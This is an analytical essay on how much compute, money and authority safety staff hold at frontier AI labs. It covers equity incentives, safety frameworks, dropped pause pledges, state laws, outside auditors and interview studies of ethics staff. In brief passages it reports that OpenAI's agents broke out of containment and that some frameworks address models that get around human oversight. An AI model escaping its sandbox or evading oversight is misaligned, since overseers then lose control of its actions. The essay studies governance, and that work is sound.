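Six per cent of Anthropic's research computing could still be a large sum. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion, including the cost of running its model, Claude, for customers. If all of that had gone on research, and the July share had applied throughout, safety's part would have been about $540 million. If half had gone on research, it would have been about $270 million. But Business Today's *Anthropic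 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic itself calls compute an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research relies more on human expertise.

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind appears to have published a comparable measurement. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to safety research in 2023, but the pledge doesn't show how much it used, so comparing it with Anthropic's 6% can't show which company did more. The labs also have no standard method for deciding which projects count as safety research, so two companies with identical research could report different shares.

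Outsiders could in principle check such figures. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log each job's chip-hours and details such as who ran it and on which model, then sort the jobs and publish the totals. It argues that ordinary logs would be too unreliable if a company had a strong reason to cheat, but that tougher auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, the error could be as large as the entire share Anthropic reported for safety.

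Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor these measurements. An earlier exercise suggests that the public would see the evaluators' main conclusions but not all the evidence behind them. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. A list of research projects with the compute for each would presumably be just as sensitive.

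### Shares, bonuses and promotion

Employees' shares give them a personal interest in the company's growth. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after a sale at $83 each. At that price, its roughly 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in equity, or $44 million each on average, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. The distribution is very uneven, and estimates of it come from models. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 5,100 employees had more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, counted only shares that people already fully owned and estimated that roughly 2,800 current and former employees had that much.

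Employees' gains depended mostly on when they joined. An employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have about $66 million on average once all of it vests, according to a New York Times analysis cited in Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. Hill's chief executive told Reuters that very junior people who joined early should do better than senior people who joined just before the listing. A safety researcher hired in 2023 may therefore be much richer than a capability researcher hired in 2026. Equity doesn't obviously favour either department, but it gives both the same reason to care about the share price.

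Equity can give employees a reason for caution. Suppose the engineer who found the open proxy holds shares worth $10 million. If a two-day delay lowers the company's value by 0.1%, stopping the test costs her $10,000. If a break-in would lower it by 30%, a one-in-fifty chance of a break-in costs her $60,000 on average, so she would gain by stopping the test. But if a two-month delay to an important model lowered the company's value by 5%, she would lose $500,000, and the delay would have to cut the chance of such a break-in by 17 percentage points for her to come out ahead. Equity therefore discourages expensive precautions, even though it encourages cheap ones. It also gives her no reason to prevent harm to strangers that never affects the share price.

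The rules on selling shares also matter, because employees who have already sold lose no money if an accident lowers the share price. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first results. After that, most must set the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must then wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An engineer who finds a serious fault therefore can't quickly sell before the news gets out, so she has more reason to get it fixed. A wealth adviser to Anthropic employees said the rules could also make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information with staff, which might help safety staff because they can object only to plans they know about.

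Many employees also intend to give shares away, which gives them a reason to want the share price to rise even if they want no money for themselves. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) reports that people who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one they pledge. Later recruits can pledge a quarter, which the company matches one for one. An early employee who pledges $5 million of stock directs $20 million to charity, and a 10% fall in the share price would cost the charities $2 million.

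Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told investors that the company had turned down very talented people who did not fit its culture and looked for those "oriented toward the public benefit". If that is true, its staff may care less about money than most, but Amodei was trying to sell shares when he said it.

The executives who settle disputes have different incentives. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders has a stake worth about $20 billion, and that together they hold a single share carrying 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Impatient shareholders could not outvote them over a delay. The founders would still face pressure from competitors, however, and they would need revenue because Anthropic has committed itself to hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic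 Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI develop its own successors and a warning that the business will otherwise lose to its rivals.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), written while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public, argues that both companies are under pressure to keep improving their models to justify their valuations. One delayed model should matter less to the wealth of Google DeepMind's employees, because the share price of its parent company, Alphabet, also depends on search and advertising.

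None of this shows whether labs pay capability researchers more than safety researchers at the same level. OpenAI advertises high salaries for security and preparedness posts, but a fair comparison would need figures for capability posts of the same seniority, including equity. The labs do not appear to publish pay by department, bonus formulas or promotion criteria. Repenning and Sterman found that industrial firms promoted people who rescued late projects, but nobody outside the labs can say whether the same happens there. A list of the people promoted to senior posts over two or three years, with the teams they came from, would provide much of the answer.

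### Does a larger share bring more influence?

Small groups can be very important in these companies. The Bloomberg columnist notes that one person wrote most of Claude's "constitution", the 84 pages of moral guidelines that Anthropic gives its model, and treats this as a sign of thin investment in safety. But someone who writes the rules for every Claude model may have more influence than a hundred evaluators whose reports executives are free to ignore. The columnist also mentions that a core team of about a dozen people, in a company of about 4,000, did most of Google DeepMind's prize-winning work on protein folding.

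A larger safety team finds more faults, and authority to stop work makes the company more likely to repair the faults the team finds. If p is the chance that the team finds a fault in time and q is the chance that the company then repairs it, the company repairs a fraction p × q of all faults. For example, a team of five with this authority might find 20% of faults and get 90% of those repaired, or 18% of all faults. A team of fifty without the authority might find 80% but get only 20% of those repaired, or 16% of all faults. If the larger team had the same authority and also got 90% of its findings repaired, the total would rise to 72%. When a lab reports only the size of its safety team, outsiders can learn something about p but can't tell how often the company repairs the faults that the team finds.

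Extra staff would not fix two problems that the Future of Life Institute raises in its 2026 index. The institute advises OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executives.

The right share is also unknown. In Gan's model, safety starts with about 9% of the compute not used to serve customers, and the neutral planner raises that to 23% in the main case. Anthropic's 6% is below both. However, the model assumes a high risk of catastrophe and AI more capable than Claude was in July 2026. If either assumption is wrong, the best share could be smaller.

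The right share may also change suddenly, so 6% might be plenty one year and far too little the next. The think tank IFP, for example, proposes setting thresholds for automated AI research that is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, policy would encourage it to move compute and talent into safety research or into deploying existing models more widely.

A lab would reveal more by publishing how much compute and how many posts its safety and security staff requested and received than by publishing only their share of the total. If a safety team used 6% of research compute, for example, it could be because the team lacked the ideas or people to use more, or because it asked for 15% and was refused the rest.

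## The authority that company policies and laws give to safety staff

A safety team with few people and little compute can still stop a project if the company's rules let it. Outsiders know about those rules mostly from the companies' safety frameworks. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, staff assess a model and give advice, but executives or an internal body decide what to do with the model. Anthropic comes closest to giving one employee a veto.

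### Who assesses, advises and decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, staff test a model and write one report on what it can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports and then, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), recommends to the leadership whether to release the model. The leadership can reject the advice, accept whatever risk remains, or decide without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision and demand information about it, and the board can reverse it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI 90% for having an advisory committee and 90% for board oversight, but only 50% for having people who can challenge management.

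Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), company experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree. If both have to agree, the officer can block a model by refusing. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the decision only after the executives have made it. But they must approve the report themselves if Anthropic's case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other companies' models.

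Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". An earlier version named three internal councils, but Google removed their names in 2025. Elsewhere, Google (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves model releases and that a council of senior managers and Alphabet directors complements it. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's one-paragraph section on governance thin.

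| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assesses risk | Staff, in two reports | Internal experts, in a Risk Report | Internal experts, with outsiders as needed |
| Advises | Safety Advisory Group | Colleagues and usually outside experts | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers |
| Decides | Leadership | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" |
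| Can overrule | Board | Board and trust must approve in one case | Not stated |
| Covers internal use | Mainly at the highest risk level | If risks clearly exceed those of earlier models | If "high-risk", for some kinds of danger |

One argument for leaving the decision with executives is that a safety officer who is responsible only for accidents has little reason to care about the harm from delay, and may stop too much work. Executives have to weigh both, but revenue from a release usually arrives long before any blame for an accident, so they may stop too little.

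### Tests and internal use

The frameworks began as rules about releasing models, and they are poorly suited to the open proxy. At OpenAI, a model whose dangerous abilities reach the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, applies to released models and covers internal ones only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model will get around human oversight.

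Google requires safeguards against misuse only for models that it releases. If a model could greatly speed up AI research, or is good at evading oversight, Google also requires safeguards for "high-risk internal deployment", but not for further development. A cyber test in a sandbox would probably count as further development. Google sets security levels for models during further development, but mainly to keep people from stealing or altering the weights.

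Anthropic's Risk Reports cover an internal model if its risks significantly exceed those the company has already analysed. This includes, at a minimum, any model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But staff may start using such a model between reports. Anthropic then has to discuss in the next report whether that decision was reasonable, by which time it is months too late to prevent it. Anthropic also has to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model is significantly riskier than its predecessors.

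So none of the three documents would much help the engineer who finds the open proxy nine days before a release. She could argue that the sandbox falls short of a promise made in one of them, but she would still have to persuade the executives who interpret that document.

The Future of Life Institute advised OpenAI in July 2026 to assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely. OpenAI began to change its rules the following month. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework because its Astra model had come close to the Critical level for cyberattacks, and that its new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also tightening sandboxes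 and network access across its research systems. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set separate protections for the research, internal use and release stages.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts gives an on-call employee more power over a running test than the 2025 framework gives the whole Safety Advisory Group. A company can therefore grant real authority to stop work through an operating procedure, and later withdraw it, and outsiders might never hear about either.

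### Pledges to pause

A promise to pause could give safety staff leverage even if they don't make the final decision, because they could point to a condition the company had already accepted. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in eight of twelve published frameworks, and conditions for halting a release in nine. Most of these conditions are vague. In the twelve-framework study, no company scored above 50% for its policy on halting development, and xAI promised only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

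Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

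Its stated reason is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It still promises to delay in two situations, both of which concern AI that could replace its entire research staff or that has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress:

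- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

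The first promise resembles the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which the leader can take only as much care as its lead allows. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race would be most dangerous. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

The argument is reasonable if a pause would not slow anyone else and if Anthropic does more good than harm by staying at the frontier. But the company has to judge both points itself, and it earns more if it decides that both are true. The change may also have weakened its safety staff in internal disputes. Under the old pledge, the company had to judge whether protections were adequate, which safety staff know most about. It now also has to judge what competitors are about to do, and executives are likely to know more about that. On Hickson's theory, influence would move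 towards whoever can make that judgment about competitors.

Anthropic could also weaken the old pledge. It decided for itself which protections were adequate, and in May 2025 it changed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The new policy at least requires the company to admit publicly when it considers its models dangerous in absolute terms, even if it believes they add little to the risk from competitors' models.

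When labs judge their own risks by comparison with competitors, the industry as a whole can accept too much risk. Suppose two labs each have a poorly protected model, and either model alone would raise the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 5%. With both available, the chance is 5.5%. Each lab can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would lower the risk by only half a percentage point, although withdrawing both would lower it by 4.5 points. Google's framework allows this kind of comparison when the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has defended such flexibility, arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

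In its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Its reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse its change.

### Scoring the promises

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, compares twelve companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It scores each framework from 0% to 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, where 0% means no mention of the subject and 10% a bare acknowledgement. One or two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that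 copied the best existing promise on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The gap was widest for governance, where the median score was 20% but a framework that copied the best existing promises would have scored 75%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0% on internal audit. SaferAI's researchers suggest that companies could borrow risk committees, risk officers and internal audits from older industries, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks. If so, the low governance scores reflect what companies chose to promise more than what was possible.

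Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture, which is close to what this reference calls safety culture. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic received 50% for mandatory security training. xAI also received 50%, partly because it said it might survey employees about future developments in AI, even though it appeared to have no meaningful safety team.

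Scores for protecting people who speak up ranged more widely. Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, each received 90%, and Microsoft and xAI each received 75%. Anthropic had promised anonymous reporting, protection from retaliation, and no contract terms that would stop employees from raising safety concerns in public. Its July 2026 policy keeps all three promises. OpenAI received 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but didn't promise not to retaliate. The researchers reported that eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or below, but these five companies all scored higher, so the number can be at most seven.

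A company can have a good safety culture that it never describes. No framework will record that an infrastructure lead fixes a proxy as soon as someone points out a problem with it. A company can also break its promises, as xAI did when it released Grok 4 without the safety document that its framework had led people to expect. The scores also depend on judgement, and SaferAI had helped G42 write the framework that came third overall. Anthropic's score is for its 2025 policy, which predates its decision to drop the pledge to pause.

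The *AI Safety Index* uses wider evidence, including surveys of companies and their record of handling whistleblowers. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke out. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D+. xAI received an F, although its framework had scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind's on governance in the SaferAI study. The wider evidence can reveal problems that a written policy does not. The Future of Life Institute considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The reviewers chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, so their grades are informed opinions.

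### What the law adds

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. According to the text that METR reproduces, a large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though lawyers don't yet know exactly what counts as a violation. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of about $1 million on computing every half hour, so the fine is unlikely to decide whether a test continues. An official finding that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt it more, particularly if it were trying to sell shares.

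Companies can also choose which document the law applies to. OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document for SB 53. Some of the promises that matter most to safety staff, such as those about pausing, may therefore not be legally binding. Penalties for breaking detailed promises also give companies a reason to make vague ones.

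SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That covers most safety staff, but perhaps not an infrastructure engineer who happens to notice an open proxy. Even with this protection, an employer and its staff can disagree about why someone lost their job, as they did after OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), reports that SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

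The proxy would require a report only after an incident, too late to prevent it. But executives who know they will have to tell the authorities about a break-in have more to lose from one. In the earlier example of the invented lab, this would raise the share of the loss that the firm bears, and so the value it places on a week of safety work.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

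The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Most of these companies already had safety teams, but the commitment could make more difference at SpaceX, which owns xAI. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Standards that gave safety staff the right to stop tests would help them more than a requirement that safety teams exist.

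### Outside auditors

Outside auditors do not depend on the managers they criticise for promotion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine whole companies as well as their models, including internal use, information security and how the company makes safety decisions. Auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, such as records of decisions and compute allocation. Boards and executives would receive the full report, and the public a summary.

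This could help safety staff even if the auditor had no power to stop anything. An engineer whose manager had ignored a warning could tell the auditor, and the board would then hear about it from someone outside the chain of command. Managers who expected this might take the warning more seriously.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first corresponds to the best current practice, in which auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend the second, which gives auditors deeper access, as a near-term goal for the leading labs. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Several of them work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and could gain from more auditing, though that work also gives them a better idea of what auditors can find.

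Companies usually choose and pay their auditors, which can give auditors a reason to soften their criticism. Suppose an auditor earns $2 million a year from a lab and expects to keep the contract for five years. If a critical report raised the chance of losing all of that income by 25 percentage points, it would cost the auditor $2.5 million on average. A reputation for missing serious faults could cost more, but only if someone later discovered the faults. The company may also control what the auditor can publish. In the SaferAI study, all twelve frameworks scored 0% for promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

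Under Anthropic's current policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice of external reviewers, who may not have a financial interest in the company. Reviewers may publish their criticisms but not confidential information. However, Anthropic has to commission such a review only when the trust asks for one, or when a report both covers AI capable of automating the company's research and omits information that outsiders would need to judge the risk. The rules for choosing reviewers do not specify who pays them. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its own procedures, but that review does not cover whether its decisions were right.

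Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors' dependence on their clients is a problem. They recommend standard contract terms that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before people move between labs and audit firms, and a body to supervise auditors, similar to the one that oversees accountants in the United States. They also want urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. For example, labs could pay into a common fund, which a regulator would use to pay the auditors it appoints. Researchers have tested this approach in other industries.

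Even a well-paid and independent auditor would arrive too late for a dispute that lasts two days. But she could ask for a list of every request made in the past year to stop a test, including who made it, who refused it and what happened next. No lab appears to publish such a list.

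## Interviews and surveys of people who do this work

Outsiders have no list of who asked to stop a test and who refused, so they have to ask the people involved. Researchers have done this most thoroughly with AI ethics staff at technology companies, whose work between 2019 and 2023 mainly concerned biased algorithms and privacy. These staff often had to persuade colleagues to delay a nearly finished product, though they did not have to contain AI agents.

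In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) asked whether people employed to look after ethics could challenge how their companies worked. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) asked what helped or hindered such people. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) examined the gap between companies' published principles and their products. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers of all kinds whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on, and what they did about those concerns.

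| Study | Who took part | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 interviewees, nearly all team leaders or other senior staff | Companies with over 1,000 employees and offices in California |
| Rakova and colleagues | 26 interviewees, 21 of them in the US | 19 organisations |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 interviewees, from more than 150 people contacted | Technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 employees or more |
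| Widder and colleagues | 115 survey respondents, 21 of whom also gave interviews | Firms of all sizes, on six continents |

### Launch dates, metrics and promotion

The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed rarely met open hostility. Product teams said they wanted to help but had no time before the launch. Product managers controlled the schedule and the budget, so ethics staff sometimes had to ask a team to pay for a fairness test from its own project budget. Teams also tended to consult ethics staff after training a model but before releasing it, when any change meant a delay. Reviews at the design stage went better.

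Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed found it hard to show what their work had achieved, because product teams counted clicks, new users and revenue. Many volunteers had trouble fitting the work into their performance reviews. At the meetings Metcalf and colleagues attended, ethics staff nearly always discussed how to get some measure of ethics into annual reviews. This is roughly what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. One person told Ali and colleagues about early advice that everything would change if the chief executive made ethics one of the company's main targets. Such a target would help only if the company could measure ethics, and ethics staff often had no clear answer when engineers asked what fairness score they had to reach.

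The lack of a measure also left the burden of proof on people who wanted safeguards. An intern at a company that made money from users' attention had to look for evidence that the company would lose more by leaving its product unchanged than by adding safeguards that reduced use. He never saw evidence that strong, so by default the product stayed as it was. He also had three bosses in three months. Frequent reorganisations are especially hard on people whose influence depends on knowing the right colleagues.

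Managers can see this differently. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that small teams could not audit every product, that each team had its own standards, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed. His first point is reasonable, and it resembles Anthropic's argument that safety is part of all its key teams. But academics had repeatedly criticised the director's company for racial bias in its algorithms, so he either had not heard about the bias or did not consider it an ethical problem. Only four of the 25 interviewees worked outside AI ethics, so the interviews are much better evidence of what it is like to be overruled than of why managers overruled people or whether they were right.

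### Persuasion and its cost

Ethics staff who could not require changes had to persuade people. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another learned who had the most influence on a team before presenting any results. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed asked in meetings what would happen if journalists at ProPublica found out. Persuasion sometimes worked. In several companies, volunteers investigated possible bias in models close to release, and their results led the companies to create full-time teams. A few organisations had also begun formal reviews, some with support from their lawyers.

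The outcome depended heavily on who raised a problem and who heard it. Several people told Rakova and colleagues that their own seniority made others listen to their concerns. A former ethics worker told Ali and colleagues that sometimes no vice-president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch. Another had left a company where he had started the AI ethics work. He had expected to be the person who found a serious problem just before or after a launch, and he had no protection if he reported it.

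The risk may also be greater for some groups than for others. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners and found that women, people of colour and disabled people reported ethical concerns more often than others. If the same is true in AI labs, the people most likely to object may also have the least support from colleagues.

Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups recommended a power to veto AI systems regardless of other considerations. Such a veto would have solved many of the interviewees' problems. But the participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and they did not have to face the consequences of a mistaken veto.

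### Which concerns companies act on

Widder and colleagues found that concerns were harder to resolve as their scope widened from bugs to deliberate features, whole products and the company's reason for existing. When an engineer reported a possible fault in safety software for construction cranes, the company investigated at once and found a data entry error. Another engineer objected to a feature that tracked employees' locations and suggested switching it off whenever they left the site. His manager shared the concern but refused to approve the fix because it was too much work. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in objecting because the only remedy was to close the business.

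The open proxy is a bug under this classification. Most people in the invented lab would agree that someone should fix it, but fixing it would delay a release. A researcher who thinks the lab should stop training more capable models is closer to the engineer at the payday lender.

Threatening to leave, or leaving, had mixed results. A developer of hospital software told his manager to discipline or fire him because he would not rush out an update that might harm patients, and management reconsidered. Some companies replaced people who resigned. One consultant thought his departure had probably doomed a project because nobody else there could finish it, as Hickson's theory would suggest.

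Savings made it easier to refuse, while dependants and work visas made it harder. An engineer on a US work visa who leaves a job may have to find another quickly or leave the country, even if they are wealthy. Frontier lab employees who have already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares can afford to resign, but those whose shares have not yet vested may have far more to lose than most of the engineers in the survey.

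### How far this applies to frontier labs

Safety staff in 2026 have several advantages over the earlier ethics staff. More than half of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed worked alone on ethics problems, and 11 did this work outside their official jobs. Labs now have paid safety teams, written frameworks and tests for dangerous abilities, and California law protects many of the staff who report serious risks. A security flaw such as an open sandbox is also easier to demonstrate than unfairness in an algorithm.

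In other ways their position may be harder. An ethics worker at a large technology company usually wanted to delay one product among many. A frontier model makes up a much larger share of a lab's business, and competitors may release theirs first. Metcalf and colleagues heard that companies often start discussing ethics only once they are confident they will survive, and a lab that thinks it is in a race may never feel that confident.

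Metcalf and colleagues point out that security staff had established practices and measures to guide them, which ethics staff lacked. They also found disagreement about whether ethics staff should report to a technology chief, a lawyer, the chief executive or the head of product. The same question matters for security, because an executive responsible for release dates has a reason to overrule a subordinate who wants to delay a release.

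Recruiters and security vendors regularly survey chief information security officers about their budgets and reporting lines. These surveys could show whether security chiefs have more say when they report to the chief executive, but they have limited relevance to labs. Most companies' security chiefs mainly defend against attackers, whereas a lab's security chief must also contain its models, which can mean restricting the research itself. Vendors also benefit if readers think security is underfunded. There are so few frontier labs that a survey of their security chiefs could hardly publish detailed answers without revealing who gave them.

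None of the four interview studies sampled frontier lab staff systematically. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has invited employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI and xAI to take an anonymous survey about how companies manage risks and concerns. It has promised a report but will not compare companies, so the results will not show whether staff can object more freely at some labs than at others. For the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the companies themselves answered questions about their whistleblowing policies. Their answers can show that a company permits anonymous reports, but not whether engineers would trust the system enough to use it.

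### Two letters from employees

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted AI companies to make four commitments:

- to have no agreements that prohibit criticism about risks, and not to punish critics by withholding money they have already earned;
- to provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
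- to support a culture in which staff can raise concerns publicly without revealing trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Five of the 13 signatories still worked at the companies, and four of those five, all at OpenAI, withheld their names. The letter said that some signatories feared retaliation. In May, according to TechRepublic, Altman had said he was embarrassed that OpenAI could have taken back former employees' vested equity, and promised to change the agreement. Thirteen people are too few to show how common these worries were, but they had worked at the companies and had direct knowledge of the confidentiality agreements they complained about.

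The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in by its agents. Its signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, including 533 employed by Anthropic, 330 by OpenAI, 191 by Google and 62 by Meta. Of the 1,134, 867 gave their names. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

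Senior people from both the capability and safety sides of the labs signed the letter, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki; and OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both companies also endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

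This makes the letter weak evidence of dissent. Employees take little risk by signing a statement that their chief executive has also signed, and may even please the boss. The letter is better evidence that people who lead capability work share some of the safety staff's fears. Ignorance of the danger is therefore a less convincing explanation when they overrule a safety team. They may think that stopping alone would achieve nothing. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause but did not want a pause itself.

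The letters also differ in whose behaviour they would change. The 2024 demands would have given employees more power against their own executives. The 2026 letter attributes the problem to competition between companies and countries. Granting its request would not give any safety team a veto, so an executive could sincerely sign the letter and still refuse a team's request for a two-day delay.

Some of the 70 signatories who added public comments described pressure at work. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think progress was dangerously fast yet, but had seen the pace pressure labs to cut corners on safety. Grace Atwood, also of Anthropic, wrote that safety gets brief attention before everyone returns to the race. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team there, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. They did not describe particular disputes with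 their managers, which is unsurprising because they were writing publicly and mostly about the industry as a whole.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, includes Andrew Trask's estimates that 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed the letter by that evening. These figures can't show which workforce is most worried. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, been busy or never seen the letter, and Anthropic's staff had encouragement from their chief executive and several co-founders.

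### Who answers, and who is missing

A low response rate leaves the true share very uncertain. Suppose that 20 of the 25 people whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had complained of pressure to launch. The share among the 150 people they contacted could be anywhere from 13%, if nobody else felt such pressure, to 97%, if everybody else did. Now suppose a researcher picked 200 lab employees at random, 140 replied, and 56 of them said a manager had overruled them on safety. The share among the 200 would be between 28% and 58%. That range is still wide, but it would rule out the claims that this almost never happens and that it happens to nearly everyone.

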